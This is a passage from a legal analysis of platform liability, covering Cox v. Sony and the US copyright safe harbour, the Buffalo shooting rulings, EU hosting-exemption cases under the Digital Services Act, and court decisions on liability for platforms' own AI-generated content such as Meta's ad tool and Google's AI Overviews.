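One way is to show inducement, meaning that the provider actively encouraged infringement. Grokster, a maker of file-sharing software, lost on this ground in 2005 because it had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for pirated music. The other is to show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Sony itself won under that test in 1984, when the Court rejected film studios' claims over its Betamax video recorder because people could also use the machine lawfully, for instance to record a programme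 and watch it later.

Cox sold internet access, which has many lawful uses, and had discouraged infringement with warnings and suspensions. PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels* quotes Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, complaining that Cox had "knowingly facilitated theft". Under Thomas's rule, Cox would still win even if that were true.

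Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not the rule. She would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, with courts sometimes inferring intent from a company's near certainty that a particular customer would infringe. Cox lacked that certainty because a notice identified only a connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might have been using. Cox also served hospitals, military bases and smaller internet providers, each with many users behind one connection. A host usually knows more than Cox did, because it can inspect the file and see which account uploaded it. Sotomayor's approach could therefore make a host liable if it ignored a well-documented complaint.

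Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Band (2026), in *Cox v. Sony*, argues that the Court had required culpable intent for over a century and that the lower courts had departed from this rule. In 1911, for example, the Court held a film company liable for an unauthorised *Ben Hur* because the company had advertised the film for public showings. It remarked in the same case that a seller would not be liable merely for knowing about a buyer's unlawful plans and being indifferent to them. *Getting Online Copyright Right* adds that lower courts had confused the conditions of the copyright defence with the rules on who is liable in the first place.

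Band is right that the Court had already rejected knowledge alone as a basis for liability. But, as Ochoa points out, the Court had never before said that inducement and tailoring were the only routes to liability, and in Grokster it had expressly left room for other common-law rules based on fault. Ochoa also thinks Thomas overlooked a difference between products and services. Sony had no further dealings with Betamax buyers, whereas Cox could cut off a subscriber at any time.

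The ruling quickly ended most of the campaign against internet providers. Record companies dropped their cases against Verizon and Altice within weeks, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. RCN, another provider, says the plaintiffs have abandoned every similar case except the one against it. AI companies are trying to use the ruling too. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, has cited it in trying to narrow a suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios reply that the ruling does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

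### The copyright safe harbour

Congress created the defence that Cox had forfeited in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Lawyers call it a safe harbour, because a service that meets its conditions does not have to pay damages for infringement by its users. The conditions appear in Section 512 of the copyright title of the U.S. Code. A host must:

1. have no knowledge of the infringing material, and no awareness of facts that make the infringement apparent, or else remove the material quickly once it does;
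2. receive no financial benefit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control;
3. remove material quickly after receiving a valid notice from the copyright owner;
4. register an agent to receive such notices;
5. adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and not interfere with standard technical measures.

A valid notice identifies the work and the infringing material, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The only thing the sender swears to under penalty of perjury is that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. The host does not have to decide whether the accusation is correct. It is not liable to the user for removing the material in good faith if it tells the user and handles any objection properly. If the user objects in a sworn counter-notice, the host must restore the material after 10 to 14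 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim about infringement can owe damages to the people harmed by the claim.

The scheme is voluntary. A host that ignores every notice loses the safe harbour, but the copyright owner must still prove infringement in the ordinary way. Sotomayor warned that after *Cox*, internet providers no longer face a realistic prospect of secondary liability, and that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete. *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)* endorses her criticism.

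She is largely right about companies that only provide internet access. They store nothing they could take down, and their main reason for terminating repeat infringers was to avoid the kind of lawsuit Cox has now won. But Ochoa notes that a host may still be directly liable because the infringing copy is on its own servers, or vicariously liable if it profits from infringement it could stop. Neither claim requires knowledge or intent, and the safe harbour covers both. Statutory damages start at $750 per work, so most hosts will find it cheaper to process notices than to risk a lawsuit. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie also expects most providers to keep following the rules.

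A ruling six days after *Cox* gave hosts another reason for caution. The photographer Michael Grecco's company alleged that it had sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices and Twitter had done nothing. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that a federal court in California let all three copyright claims proceed, partly because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The court had to assume that the allegations were true, and Ochoa considers its distinction between Cox and Twitter tenuous. But Rub, in *The Cox Shock*, expects more rulings like it, because judges who dislike letting those who knowingly help infringers escape liability will stretch the rules on direct liability, vicarious liability or inducement. Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, does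 not think *Cox* is "a get-out-of-jail-free card" for ignoring notices.

### Do these rules reward companies for not looking?

Critics of intent-based rules object that a company can protect itself by learning as little as possible about its users. If nobody at the code host checks uploads, nobody can prove that the host knew about the password stealer, let alone that it wanted the thief to succeed.

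That objection applies more directly to rules based on knowledge. Under the test the Supreme Court rejected in *Cox*, a company that investigated its users could create evidence against itself. Thomas's rule removes much of that risk, since Cox knew about the infringement and still won. A company can now investigate without becoming liable for contributory infringement, even if it finds infringement and continues as before. Rub calls that result unjust and inefficient.

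Hosts that rely on the safe harbour still have a reason not to search for infringing material. Section 512 does not require them to monitor their services, and courts have held that only knowledge of specific infringing material triggers the duty to remove it. A host that searches its uploads may therefore take on duties it would have avoided by waiting for notices. *Taamneh* creates a similar incentive, because a plaintiff who can show that a platform knew more has to prove less assistance.

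Courts can limit this tactic by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case that Ochoa discusses, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who suspects that a file is malicious and orders staff not to open complaints about it might meet that test. An executive who never hires reviewers would not, because the Court held that recklessness and negligence are not enough. The objection therefore still applies to the most common way of avoiding knowledge, which is to spend little on moderation.

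### The Buffalo shooting and the break in causation

A plaintiff who sues over a platform's own design does not have to prove that the company meant to help a wrongdoer, but must still prove causation. In May 2022, Payton Gendron, who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online, killed ten Black people and wounded three other people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued several social media companies, alleging that the companies had designed their services to encourage compulsive use and promote extreme material, and had helped to radicalise him.

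A state appeals court dismissed the cases in July 2025 by three votes to two, relying on Section 230 and the First Amendment (Goldman, *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*). On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*), but used different reasoning for Meta, Alphabet and Reddit. The majority held that even if everything in the complaints was true, Gendron's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain", and the murders were not a natural and foreseeable result of how those companies had designed their platforms.

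The plaintiffs had not identified the features that supposedly made Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan addictive, so the court left in place the ruling that Section 230 barred the claims against them.

The majority had only four of the seven votes, and one of the four, Judge Caitlin Halligan, joined the short unsigned opinion but also wrote separately. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) therefore describes the split as 3-1-3. Halligan emphasised that Gendron had planned the attack extensively, and said she knew of no court that had found provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime. She added that liability would sweep very broadly if a correlation between social media use and one user's crime were enough. The three dissenters, led by Judge Jenny Rivera, thought the families had alleged enough for the case to continue.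 They cited Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" whose mental health had seriously deteriorated.

Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the companies wrongfully designed addictive products, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case even though the companies won. A footnote in the majority opinion limits the holding to the case's "unusual facts", where the allegedly addictive features harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. A New York teenager who says Instagram damaged her own mental health would not face the same break in causation, and Halligan had "little doubt" that such a plaintiff could allege a sufficient connection.

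### How much support the responsibility reading gets

These cases strengthen the responsibility reading of "no company goes to jail" where a company offers a general service, a user independently commits a wrong, and the company's only fault is failing to stop it. That argument does not depend on Section 230, so repealing the statute would not by itself make platforms liable for every crime their users commit.

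The same argument does not work for every legal wrong. Defamation does not require intent to help the author, so without Section 230 a host that refused to remove a known libel could again be liable as a distributor. In trademark law, a company can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. That rule still applies, though Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to challenge it.

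A defence on the merits can also take much longer to establish than Section 230 protection. The platforms in *Taamneh* and the Buffalo cases won at the complaint stage, without a trial, but Cox won only after a 12-day trial and two rounds of appeal, nearly eight years after the record companies sued.

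## How EU law exempts neutral hosts, and how its courts narrowed the exemption

Unlike Section 230 in the US, the EU's hosting exemption does not protect a host that keeps a post online after learning that it is libellous. But the exemption covers more areas of law than Section 230, applying to copyright, defamation, criminal law and most other fields. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, narrowed the exemption in three judgments between December 2025 and July 2026. On one reading, the second judgment removes the exemption for any service that ranks its users' posts.

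### From the e-Commerce Directive to the Digital Services Act

The exemption dates from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which required each member state to write it into national law. The Digital Services Act (DSA) repeats it in a regulation, which applies directly throughout the EU. Since February 2024, Articles 4 to 8 of the DSA have replaced Articles 12 to 15 of the directive.

| DSA | Directive | Rule |
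|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Article 12 | A service that only transmits data is exempt if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the content. |
| Article 5 | Article 13 | A service that keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission is exempt if it leaves them unaltered and deletes them once it learns that the original is gone. |
| Article 6 | Article 14 | A host is exempt if it does not know of illegal material, or removes it promptly once it knows. |
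| Article 7 | None | A service does not lose its exemption solely because it searches for illegal material in good faith. |
| Article 8 | Article 15 | Authorities may not require a service to monitor everything or to go looking for illegal activity. |

As an internet provider, Cox would have come under Article 4, which lets a company keep its exemption even if it knows about users' infringement. The code host comes under Article 6, which sets a stricter standard for damages than for other liability. To stay exempt from damages, a host must remove material promptly once it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent, even if it has not confirmed them. A host that received a dozen detailed complaints about the same password stealer would probably not escape a damages claim just because it never opened the file.

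Article 6 does not exempt a host when the user acts under the host's authority or control. It also does not exempt a marketplace from liability under consumer law if the marketplace makes a trader's product look like its own. The exemption protects a host from damages and penalties, but a court can still order the host to stop or prevent an infringement.

### One report, from notice to removal

In the earlier example, a user of the code host posted a comment falsely accusing a programmer of hiding password stealers in her projects. Article 16 of the DSA requires the host to give her an easy electronic way to report the comment. Her notice should explain why the comment is illegal, give its exact address, and include her name and email address. She must also confirm that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. The host must acknowledge receiving the notice.

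A notice counts as knowledge of a specific illegal item if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If she writes only that the comment is a lie, the host cannot tell who is right, and it keeps its exemption even if it leaves the comment up. Her notice does count as knowledge if she attaches a court judgment finding the accusation false and defamatory, because the host can then easily see that the comment is illegal.

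The EU host must then judge the accusation diligently, objectively and in good time, whereas American copyright law does not require a host to judge it. The EU host must also tell the programmer what it decided, how she can challenge the decision, and whether it used software to reach it.

If the comment is plainly illegal, the host must remove it "expeditiously", though the DSA doesn't specify a number of hours. The host must also give the user who wrote it a statement of reasons. Unless the platform is a small business, that user can also complain to it free of charge and take the dispute to an independent settlement body. These rights give a host some reason not to delete every reported post, but it still risks more by wrongly keeping a post, which can lead to damages, than by wrongly deleting one, which usually leads only to a complaint.

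If the host ignores the judgment she sent, it loses its exemption for that comment, and she can sue it for damages under national law. It remains exempt for the period before it knew the comment was illegal. A regulator can separately penalise it for failing to process notices.

These steps are the same whether a person or a model wrote the comment. AI tools could still make the procedure more expensive, because they may multiply the posts that people report, and a host must assess each notice.

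### Monitoring and the risk duties of very large platforms

Article 8 bans general monitoring but allows specific orders. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) confirms that once a national court has declared the accusation illegal, it can order the host to remove identical or similar copies. Software can search for a known text without anyone reading the rest of the site.

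Article 7 addresses the problem that Prodigy faced, but it protects only the act of searching for illegal material. A host must still remove whatever illegal material it finds, so it has the same reason not to look as a host under the American copyright safe harbour.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties, which do not depend on any single post. Under Article 34, they must assess at least once a year how their services could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children, among other risks. The assessment must cover their recommendation algorithms, moderation and advertising systems. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find. One listed measure is prominently marking generated or manipulated images, audio and video that could pass as authentic.

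The European Commission enforces these duties, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A platform can be exempt from liability for every scam advertisement it hosts and still break Article 35 because its system for catching scams is poor. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating how Booking.com handles fraudulent listings and how Meta handles deceptive advertisements. The responsibility reading of "no company goes to jail" is weak when the platform itself has broken a duty.

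### Russmedia: personal data

On 1 August 2018, somebody used publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital, to falsely advertise a woman as offering sexual services. The advertisement included her telephone number and photographs of her used without her consent. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her damages. A second court reversed that decision because Russmedia was merely a host, and a third asked the Court of Justice how the exemption relates to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

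The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Russmedia could be a joint controller with the anonymous advertiser. According to the Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025* (2026), Russmedia's terms let it use, copy, modify and pass on advertisements without needing a reason, so it was publishing the data partly for its own commercial purposes. It also set the headings, presentation and duration of the advertisements, and made unlawful ones easier to post by accepting them anonymously.

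The Court therefore held that a marketplace has duties before it publishes an advertisement. If it should expect advertisements containing sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, it must identify them and check that the advertiser is the person they describe. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse to publish unless there is proof of that person's explicit consent or another legal ground. It must also take technical measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements.

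Russmedia could not rely on the hosting exemption for a breach of these duties, because the e-Commerce Directive does not apply to questions of data protection. The exemption still covers other kinds of claim. The Court added that the duties do not amount to general monitoring. This is doubtful, because a marketplace can find the advertisements that contain sensitive data only by examining all of them.

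A company can therefore follow the notice procedure almost perfectly and still be liable. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) stresses this point and notes that people already read the judgment very differently. A narrow reading would limit it to classified advertisements that users can post anonymously. But most large platforms also claim broad rights over uploads and decide how to display them, so the reasoning about who is a controller is hard to limit to such advertisements. The duties to check in advance are easier to limit because they concern sensitive data. The accusation against the programmer is personal data but not sensitive data.

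### WebGroup and Coyote System: control by algorithm

The judgment of 16 June 2026 joined two French disputes. In the first, WebGroup and NKL Associates, Czech companies that run pornographic websites, objected to a French demand that they verify visitors' ages. The Court held that France could not apply a general criminal prohibition to services established in other member states. France could act against particular services but, except in urgent cases, only after asking the Czech authorities to intervene and notifying both them and the Commission.

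The second dispute matters much more for platforms. Coyote System runs a driving app whose users warn one another about roadside checks. Sousa (2026), in *CJEU*, explains that French law lets the authorities ban such services, in a limited area and for a limited time, from passing on warnings that could interfere with investigations into serious crimes. Coyote replied that it was a neutral host and that the ban would force it to monitor everything its users sent.

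To answer the point about monitoring, the Court first considered whether Coyote was a host at all. It reasoned as follows:

1. The exemption covers only a neutral service, whose activity is technical, automatic and passive. Such a service has neither knowledge of the material nor control over it.
2. Knowledge and control are separate conditions. A service that has control is not neutral, even if automation means that nobody there ever sees the material.
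3. A service can exercise control through an algorithm that it has set up in advance.
4. An algorithm that merely categorises and indexes material does not amount to control. One that determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" material reaches people does.

A service in that position is not "hosting" in the legal sense, so it loses the exemption and, with it, the protection against general monitoring obligations. The Court added that Coyote's monitoring argument would fail even if it were a host, because software could block warnings from a defined area without anyone reading them.

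The Court left it to the French court to decide whether Coyote had control. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* explains that the app's algorithm combined users' reports, filtered out those that other evidence had not confirmed, and generated traffic information from the rest. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court on the case, thought this created a new body of information. Ranking finished posts on a social network is different, but the Court did not make its test depend on that difference.

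On the code host, a search page that lists every project matching a query looks like indexing, while a home page that selects projects to keep each visitor on the site looks much more like control. If the home page cost the host its exemption, promptly removing the password stealer after a complaint would no longer guarantee protection from a damages claim. The Court's wording also seems to apply to the whole service, not just to the items its algorithm promoted.

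### AGCOM v Google: knowledge through revenue sharing

A month later, on 16 July 2026, the Court considered a host's knowledge rather than its control. Italy bans all gambling advertising, including indirect advertising. In 2022, its communications regulator, AGCOM, fined Google €750,000 over five YouTube channels that promoted gambling websites, and ordered it to remove 630 videos. The channels invited viewers of any age to send in videos of their winnings and paid for the ones they used.

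The channels belonged to YouTube's partner programme, under which Google shares advertising revenue with creators. Before admitting a channel, Google reviews its main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions. An Italian court still ruled that Google was an exempt host. On appeal, Italy's highest administrative court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

AGCOM argued that the exemption was irrelevant because the e-Commerce Directive does not apply to gambling. The Court agreed that the directive does not cover gambling advertising, but held that it does cover hosting such advertising, since a neutral host stores all videos in the same way.

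The Court then considered what Google knew. A platform does not lose its neutrality because it happens to come across an illegal video, receives a complaint about one, or uses software to detect them. Otherwise, the Court noted, the rule protecting hosts that remove material they know about would have no purpose. But a platform is no longer neutral if its activity makes it aware of the "essential content" that a user has uploaded. The partner review had that effect, whether people or software carried it out. In the judgment, reprinted in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), the Court concluded that Google "could not reasonably have been unaware" that the channels were about gambling, but left the Italian court to check the facts.

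*New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (Schmon, 2026), a critique for EFF, objects that the Court appears to treat a review of eligibility as knowledge of specific illegal content. The objection has little force on these facts, because Italy bans nearly all promotion of gambling, so Google knew most of what it needed to know from the channels' theme. It has more force when the illegal material is unrelated to the theme. If Google admits a cookery channel to the programme and one of its older videos libels a restaurant, Google does not learn of the libel by knowing that the channel is about cooking. Yet the Court's formal answer denies the exemption to any platform that shares revenue with a creator after such a review, whether or not the illegal material relates to the channel's theme.

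The ruling also penalises a company for checking the people it pays. Article 7 of the DSA may not help, because it protects searches for illegal material, whereas Google reviewed channels, partly for originality and quality, to decide whether they qualified for payment. A platform that reviews partners' channels to keep out mass-produced AI videos would be collecting the same kind of knowledge that made Google lose its neutral status.

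### Do ranked feeds lose the exemption?

Many lawyers think *Coyote* has largely abolished the exemption for social media. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* warns of a flood of claims over users' posts, and suggests that any automatic recommendation or moderation system might be enough for a platform to lose the exemption. *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* (FitzGerald, 2026) says that the ruling, taken at face value, "eviscerates" Europe's equivalent of Section 230. A commentary from Edge Hill University considers personalised "For You" pages, trending lists and paid promotion to be at risk, but says chronological feeds may remain protected.

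Others read the judgment more narrowly. They point to *YouTube and Cyando*, a 2021 case in which the Court treated YouTube as potentially exempt even though it ranked videos and recommended them based on users' preferences. The Court cited that case in *Coyote* without overruling it. According to Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, ordinary recommendation therefore remains compatible with neutrality, and a platform loses the exemption only if its algorithm also sets priorities in the platform's own interest. De Bandt also denies that every ranking system counts as control. Schmon would ask who controls the information itself rather than its order.

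The narrow reading has two weaknesses. The first is that *YouTube and Cyando* was mainly about specific knowledge of illegal material, as Schmon acknowledges. *Coyote* makes control a separate ground for losing the exemption, so the older case can remain fully valid and still not help a platform that ranks posts. The second is the idea of the platform's "own interest". A video service recommends what viewers like because satisfied viewers watch more advertisements, so the same algorithm serves both the platform's interest and the viewers'. The Court of Justice of the European Union included the operator's interest in its test, but its press release, *Information society services* (2026), states the rule without it.

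The broad reading goes too far on moderation, at least where a platform is looking for illegal material. In *AGCOM*, the Court repeated that using software to detect such material does not make a platform's role active. A filter that blocks *lawful* material is less clearly safe. If the code host used software to reject all AI-generated programs, it would be deciding in advance, for its own reasons, which uploads other people could see. Under a literal reading of *Coyote*, that might count as control, and Article 7 covers only searches for illegal material and steps to comply with the law. A court may well reject that reading. Still, the possibility complicates the observer's prediction that fear of liability will lead to a ban on AI-generated code, because the ban itself could increase the host's exposure.

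### What carries over to the DSA

All three judgments interpret the old directive. *Russmedia* is the easiest to apply under the DSA, because the DSA also leaves data protection law intact. The main basis for applying the other two is recital 18, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, which denies the exemption to a service whose active role gives it "knowledge of, or control over" users' information. Linklaters and Matheson both think the Court could well reach the same result under the DSA.

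There are good arguments against a simple transfer. Schmon notes that the DSA's negotiators rejected proposals to remove the exemption for platforms that organise or promote users' content. Recital 22 adopts the main point of *YouTube and Cyando*, that recommending material according to users' profiles does not in itself give a platform specific knowledge of illegal content. But the recital does not mention control, so it leaves the central question of *Coyote* open.

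The DSA defines an online platform as a type of hosting service, and Articles 16, 34 and 35 apply only to hosts or to platforms. If a service that ranks posts were not "hosting" under the DSA either, the largest social networks might escape duties that legislators wrote with them in mind, including the duty to assess the risks of their ranking algorithms. The Court could avoid that result by treating such a service as a host when applying the duties but not when applying the exemption. The text provides no obvious way to do this, but letting those networks escape the duties would defeat much of the DSA's purpose.

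### Liability under national law

Even when a platform loses the EU exemption, someone must still show that it broke a law, just as in the United States when a platform loses Section 230 protection. Outside the fields that EU law has harmonised, national law determines what that requires. According to Matheson, a platform might argue that it was not at fault, that it did not cause the harm, or that the material was legal. Linklaters explains that liability for libel may depend on whether the country treats the platform as a publisher of the post. Courts could often leave such questions undecided when the exemption settled the case. A platform may now have to argue them separately in many countries, against claimants who prefer to sue a company that they can find and that can pay.

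One of the first national rulings to apply *Coyote* went against Meta. Scammers had used the name and logo of Finanzfluss, a German financial education company, and the face of its co-founder Thomas Kehl in fake profiles and paid advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. People who clicked were led to WhatsApp groups that promoted fraudulent investments. According to Baneke and colleagues, Finanzfluss and Kehl reported more than 250 infringements in one month and sent Meta a description of how to recognise the fakes. Meta removed what they reported, sometimes after weeks, but new fakes appeared almost daily, and Finanzfluss had to assign a full-time employee to the problem.

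They sued under German intellectual property and personality law, which protects a person's name and image. Meta argued that it only provided the technical infrastructure, but on 16 September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected that defence under Article 6 of the DSA. *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Hof, 2026) describes the court's reasoning that Meta controlled distribution through its advertising auctions and feed algorithms, so whether Meta knew of a particular scam did not matter. The court ordered Meta to stop the infringements and disclose information about them, and held it liable for damages.

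Meta might have lost part of this case even under the older understanding of the exemption, because it left some reported fakes up for weeks. Its responsibility for fakes that nobody had yet reported is new. *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* (Johnson, 2026), an article for the think tank ITIF, calls this standard unrealistic and would direct enforcement at the fraudsters. That position is reasonable for a small forum but less persuasive for Meta, which sells the advertisements. Internal documents obtained by Reuters, which Baneke and colleagues cite, show that Meta projected about $16 billion a year, or 10% of its revenue, from advertising for scams and illegal goods, and removed a suspected scam only when its system was at least 95% certain. A company that is exempt until it knows about a scam has little reason to lower that threshold.

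The Frankfurt court thought that some social networks could still qualify for the exemption under its reasoning. It distinguished services that largely let users select what they see, and cited Mastodon and Bluesky because it believed that both showed posts in purely chronological order. Hof points out that Bluesky has offered a personalised feed since 2023, but thinks that the underlying idea is sound and could extend to algorithms that users choose, a question the court did not decide. If other courts accept the distinction, a platform could try to recover the exemption by giving users control of the feed, without banning any kind of upload.

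## Who answers when the platform's own AI makes the material

Section 230 and the EU's hosting exemption both protect a service for information that someone else supplied. A platform that runs its own AI model finds this condition harder to meet, because the model composes new text or images. Suppose a visitor asks the code host's AI assistant whether a certain programmer can be trusted, and the assistant replies that she hides password stealers in her projects. The accusation is false, and no user wrote it. If she sues for defamation in the United States, the host will struggle to show that "another information content provider" was the source. The EU exemption, Article 6 of the DSA, covers only information "provided by a recipient of the service", so the host has much the same problem under EU law.

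The programmer would still have to prove defamation, but the host could no longer end the case early by naming someone else as the author.

### From uploads to answers

A platform's legal position depends on how much its own tool adds to the material. Courts have ruled on only some of the situations below, mostly in preliminary decisions.

| How AI is involved | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
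| A user makes an image with an outside AI tool and uploads it | Section 230 protects the platform as it would for a photograph. | The hosting exemption applies on the same terms as for a photograph. |
| The platform's tool rewrites a customer's advertisement | One trial court refused to apply Section 230 at an early stage. | The exemption is doubtful, and a platform that controls who sees its advertisements may lose it anyway. |
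| A search engine's AI summarises other websites | Section 230 probably covers passages copied from those sites, but not new claims. | A German court treated the summary as the search engine's own words. |
| A chatbot answers a question | Section 230 is a weak defence, and the main cases have turned on fault and product design. | The exemption probably does not apply, so liability depends on national law and EU product liability rules. |

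The harder cases begin when the platform's tool works on something a customer has supplied.

### Scam advertisements and Meta's writing tool

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in northern California decided two cases about Facebook and Instagram advertisements for pump-and-dump schemes. In these schemes, criminals talk up a nearly worthless share and then sell their holdings to the people they fooled. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, compares the rulings.

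In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text, images and video to promote an advertiser's message. An advertiser promising astronomical weekly returns would get back advertisements that combined that promise with new material. Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because Meta had allegedly generated some of the false statements itself.

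In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers ran advertisements that used the plaintiffs' likenesses to fake their endorsement of certain investments. These plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed their case under Section 230 because the scammers alone had chosen what the advertisements said and Meta's tools for spreading them were content-neutral. An EU court might well treat the same amplification as control that disqualifies a platform from its exemption, as the Frankfurt court did in Finanzfluss's case against Meta.

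Meta also argued in *Bouck* that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to rely on software and could not plead ignorance as a result. Eric Goldman's blog objects that Seeborg barely examined when a machine can be said to know something. In *AGCOM v Google*, the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view to Seeborg's, that it did not matter whether people or software had reviewed the YouTube channels.

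Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* case on 11 June, under a 1998 federal statute that prevents investors from using state law to bring certain large suits over false statements connected with buying securities. The statute applied because the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped write the advertisements, which made the case one about Meta's own false statements. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. The plaintiffs could in theory sue under federal securities law, but according to Goldman's blog they probably won't, because such claims are hard to plead.

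*Bouck* is therefore a modest precedent. It does not bind other courts, and Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true. It may also go too far, since the material contribution test concerns only what makes the material unlawful. A tool that adds a handsome picture to a scammer's lie makes the lie more persuasive but adds nothing false, whereas if the tool invents a guaranteed return that the scammer never mentioned, Meta has supplied a false claim itself. Establishing which happened requires evidence of what the scammers typed and what the tool added, and the case ended before anyone had to produce it.

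### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google's search engine often displays an "AI Overview", a summary written by its model, alongside the usual links. In January 2026, searches for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam" produced overviews that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. They linked the publisher and one of its subsidiaries to unrelated companies with a reputation for trapping customers in subscriptions. The first source they cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher.

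The publishers sent Google a lawyer's letter and an email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the emailed complaint, so they submitted it again through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced similar text. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims.

Google relied on two decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, from 2013 and 2018, under which a search engine has to act only after someone tells it about a violation. The Munich court gave several reasons why those decisions did not apply:

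- The overviews presented the results in their own words and structure, and ended with advice on what the reader should do.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone, whereas it usually cannot investigate whether a linked website is accurate.
- People need search results to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.

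The court also considered what would happen to the victims if Google were not responsible. They could not sue the websites the model had drawn on, because those websites had never made the accusations. The court concluded that the overviews were Google's own content and that Google could not rely on the hosting exemption.

Google answered that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. An overview makes a complete statement and gives no warning that it may be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. The Decoder (2026) reports that Google repeated in its public response that "people can dig deeper and verify".

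The reasoning is persuasive for invented claims, but less so for an overview that accurately summarises someone else's libel. The court gave weight to the overviews' wording and structure as well as the invented claims, so a later claimant could argue that even an accurate summary is Google's own statement. The court also left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. Google would have lost on either answer, because the publishers had complained.

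The ruling is an interim injunction that Google can appeal, and it awarded no damages. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed that case because the overview was not false. The Munich publishers also lost on two points, because they had not disproved a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, and another statement they objected to did not appear in the overviews.

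If Google disobeys the order, the court can fine it up to €250,000 for each violation. The order also threatens members of Google's management with detention of up to six months, or two years in total. German courts routinely include this threat in injunctions, and the detention would punish disobedience rather than the original false statement. Still, it is an exception to the claim that no one can be jailed over a company's legal trouble.

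### Does the user's prompt supply the content?

Because a model normally writes only when someone asks it to, a company can argue that the user who wrote the prompt is the author and the model is only a tool, like a word processor. Seeborg considered this argument in *Bouck*. He accepted that Meta's tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' input, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

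Since a post can have more than one author under Section 230, showing that the user contributed is not enough. The company must also show that its model did not contribute to whatever makes the material unlawful, and that depends on the request:

- If a user types the false accusation about the programmer and asks the assistant only to correct the spelling, the host should keep its protection, as it would if a moderator had made the corrections.
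- If the user asks for a convincing post accusing her of hiding password stealers, the accusation still comes from the user, and the host has a respectable argument that its assistant supplied only the style. The argument fails for any false details the assistant adds, such as a number of victims.
- If the user asks what the programmer is known for and the assistant invents the accusation, the user supplied only her name. The host has almost no argument left.

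The Munich searches fall between the last two. The query already contained the word "scam", but Google's autocomplete had suggested it, and the model answered "Yes" and invented the links to other companies.

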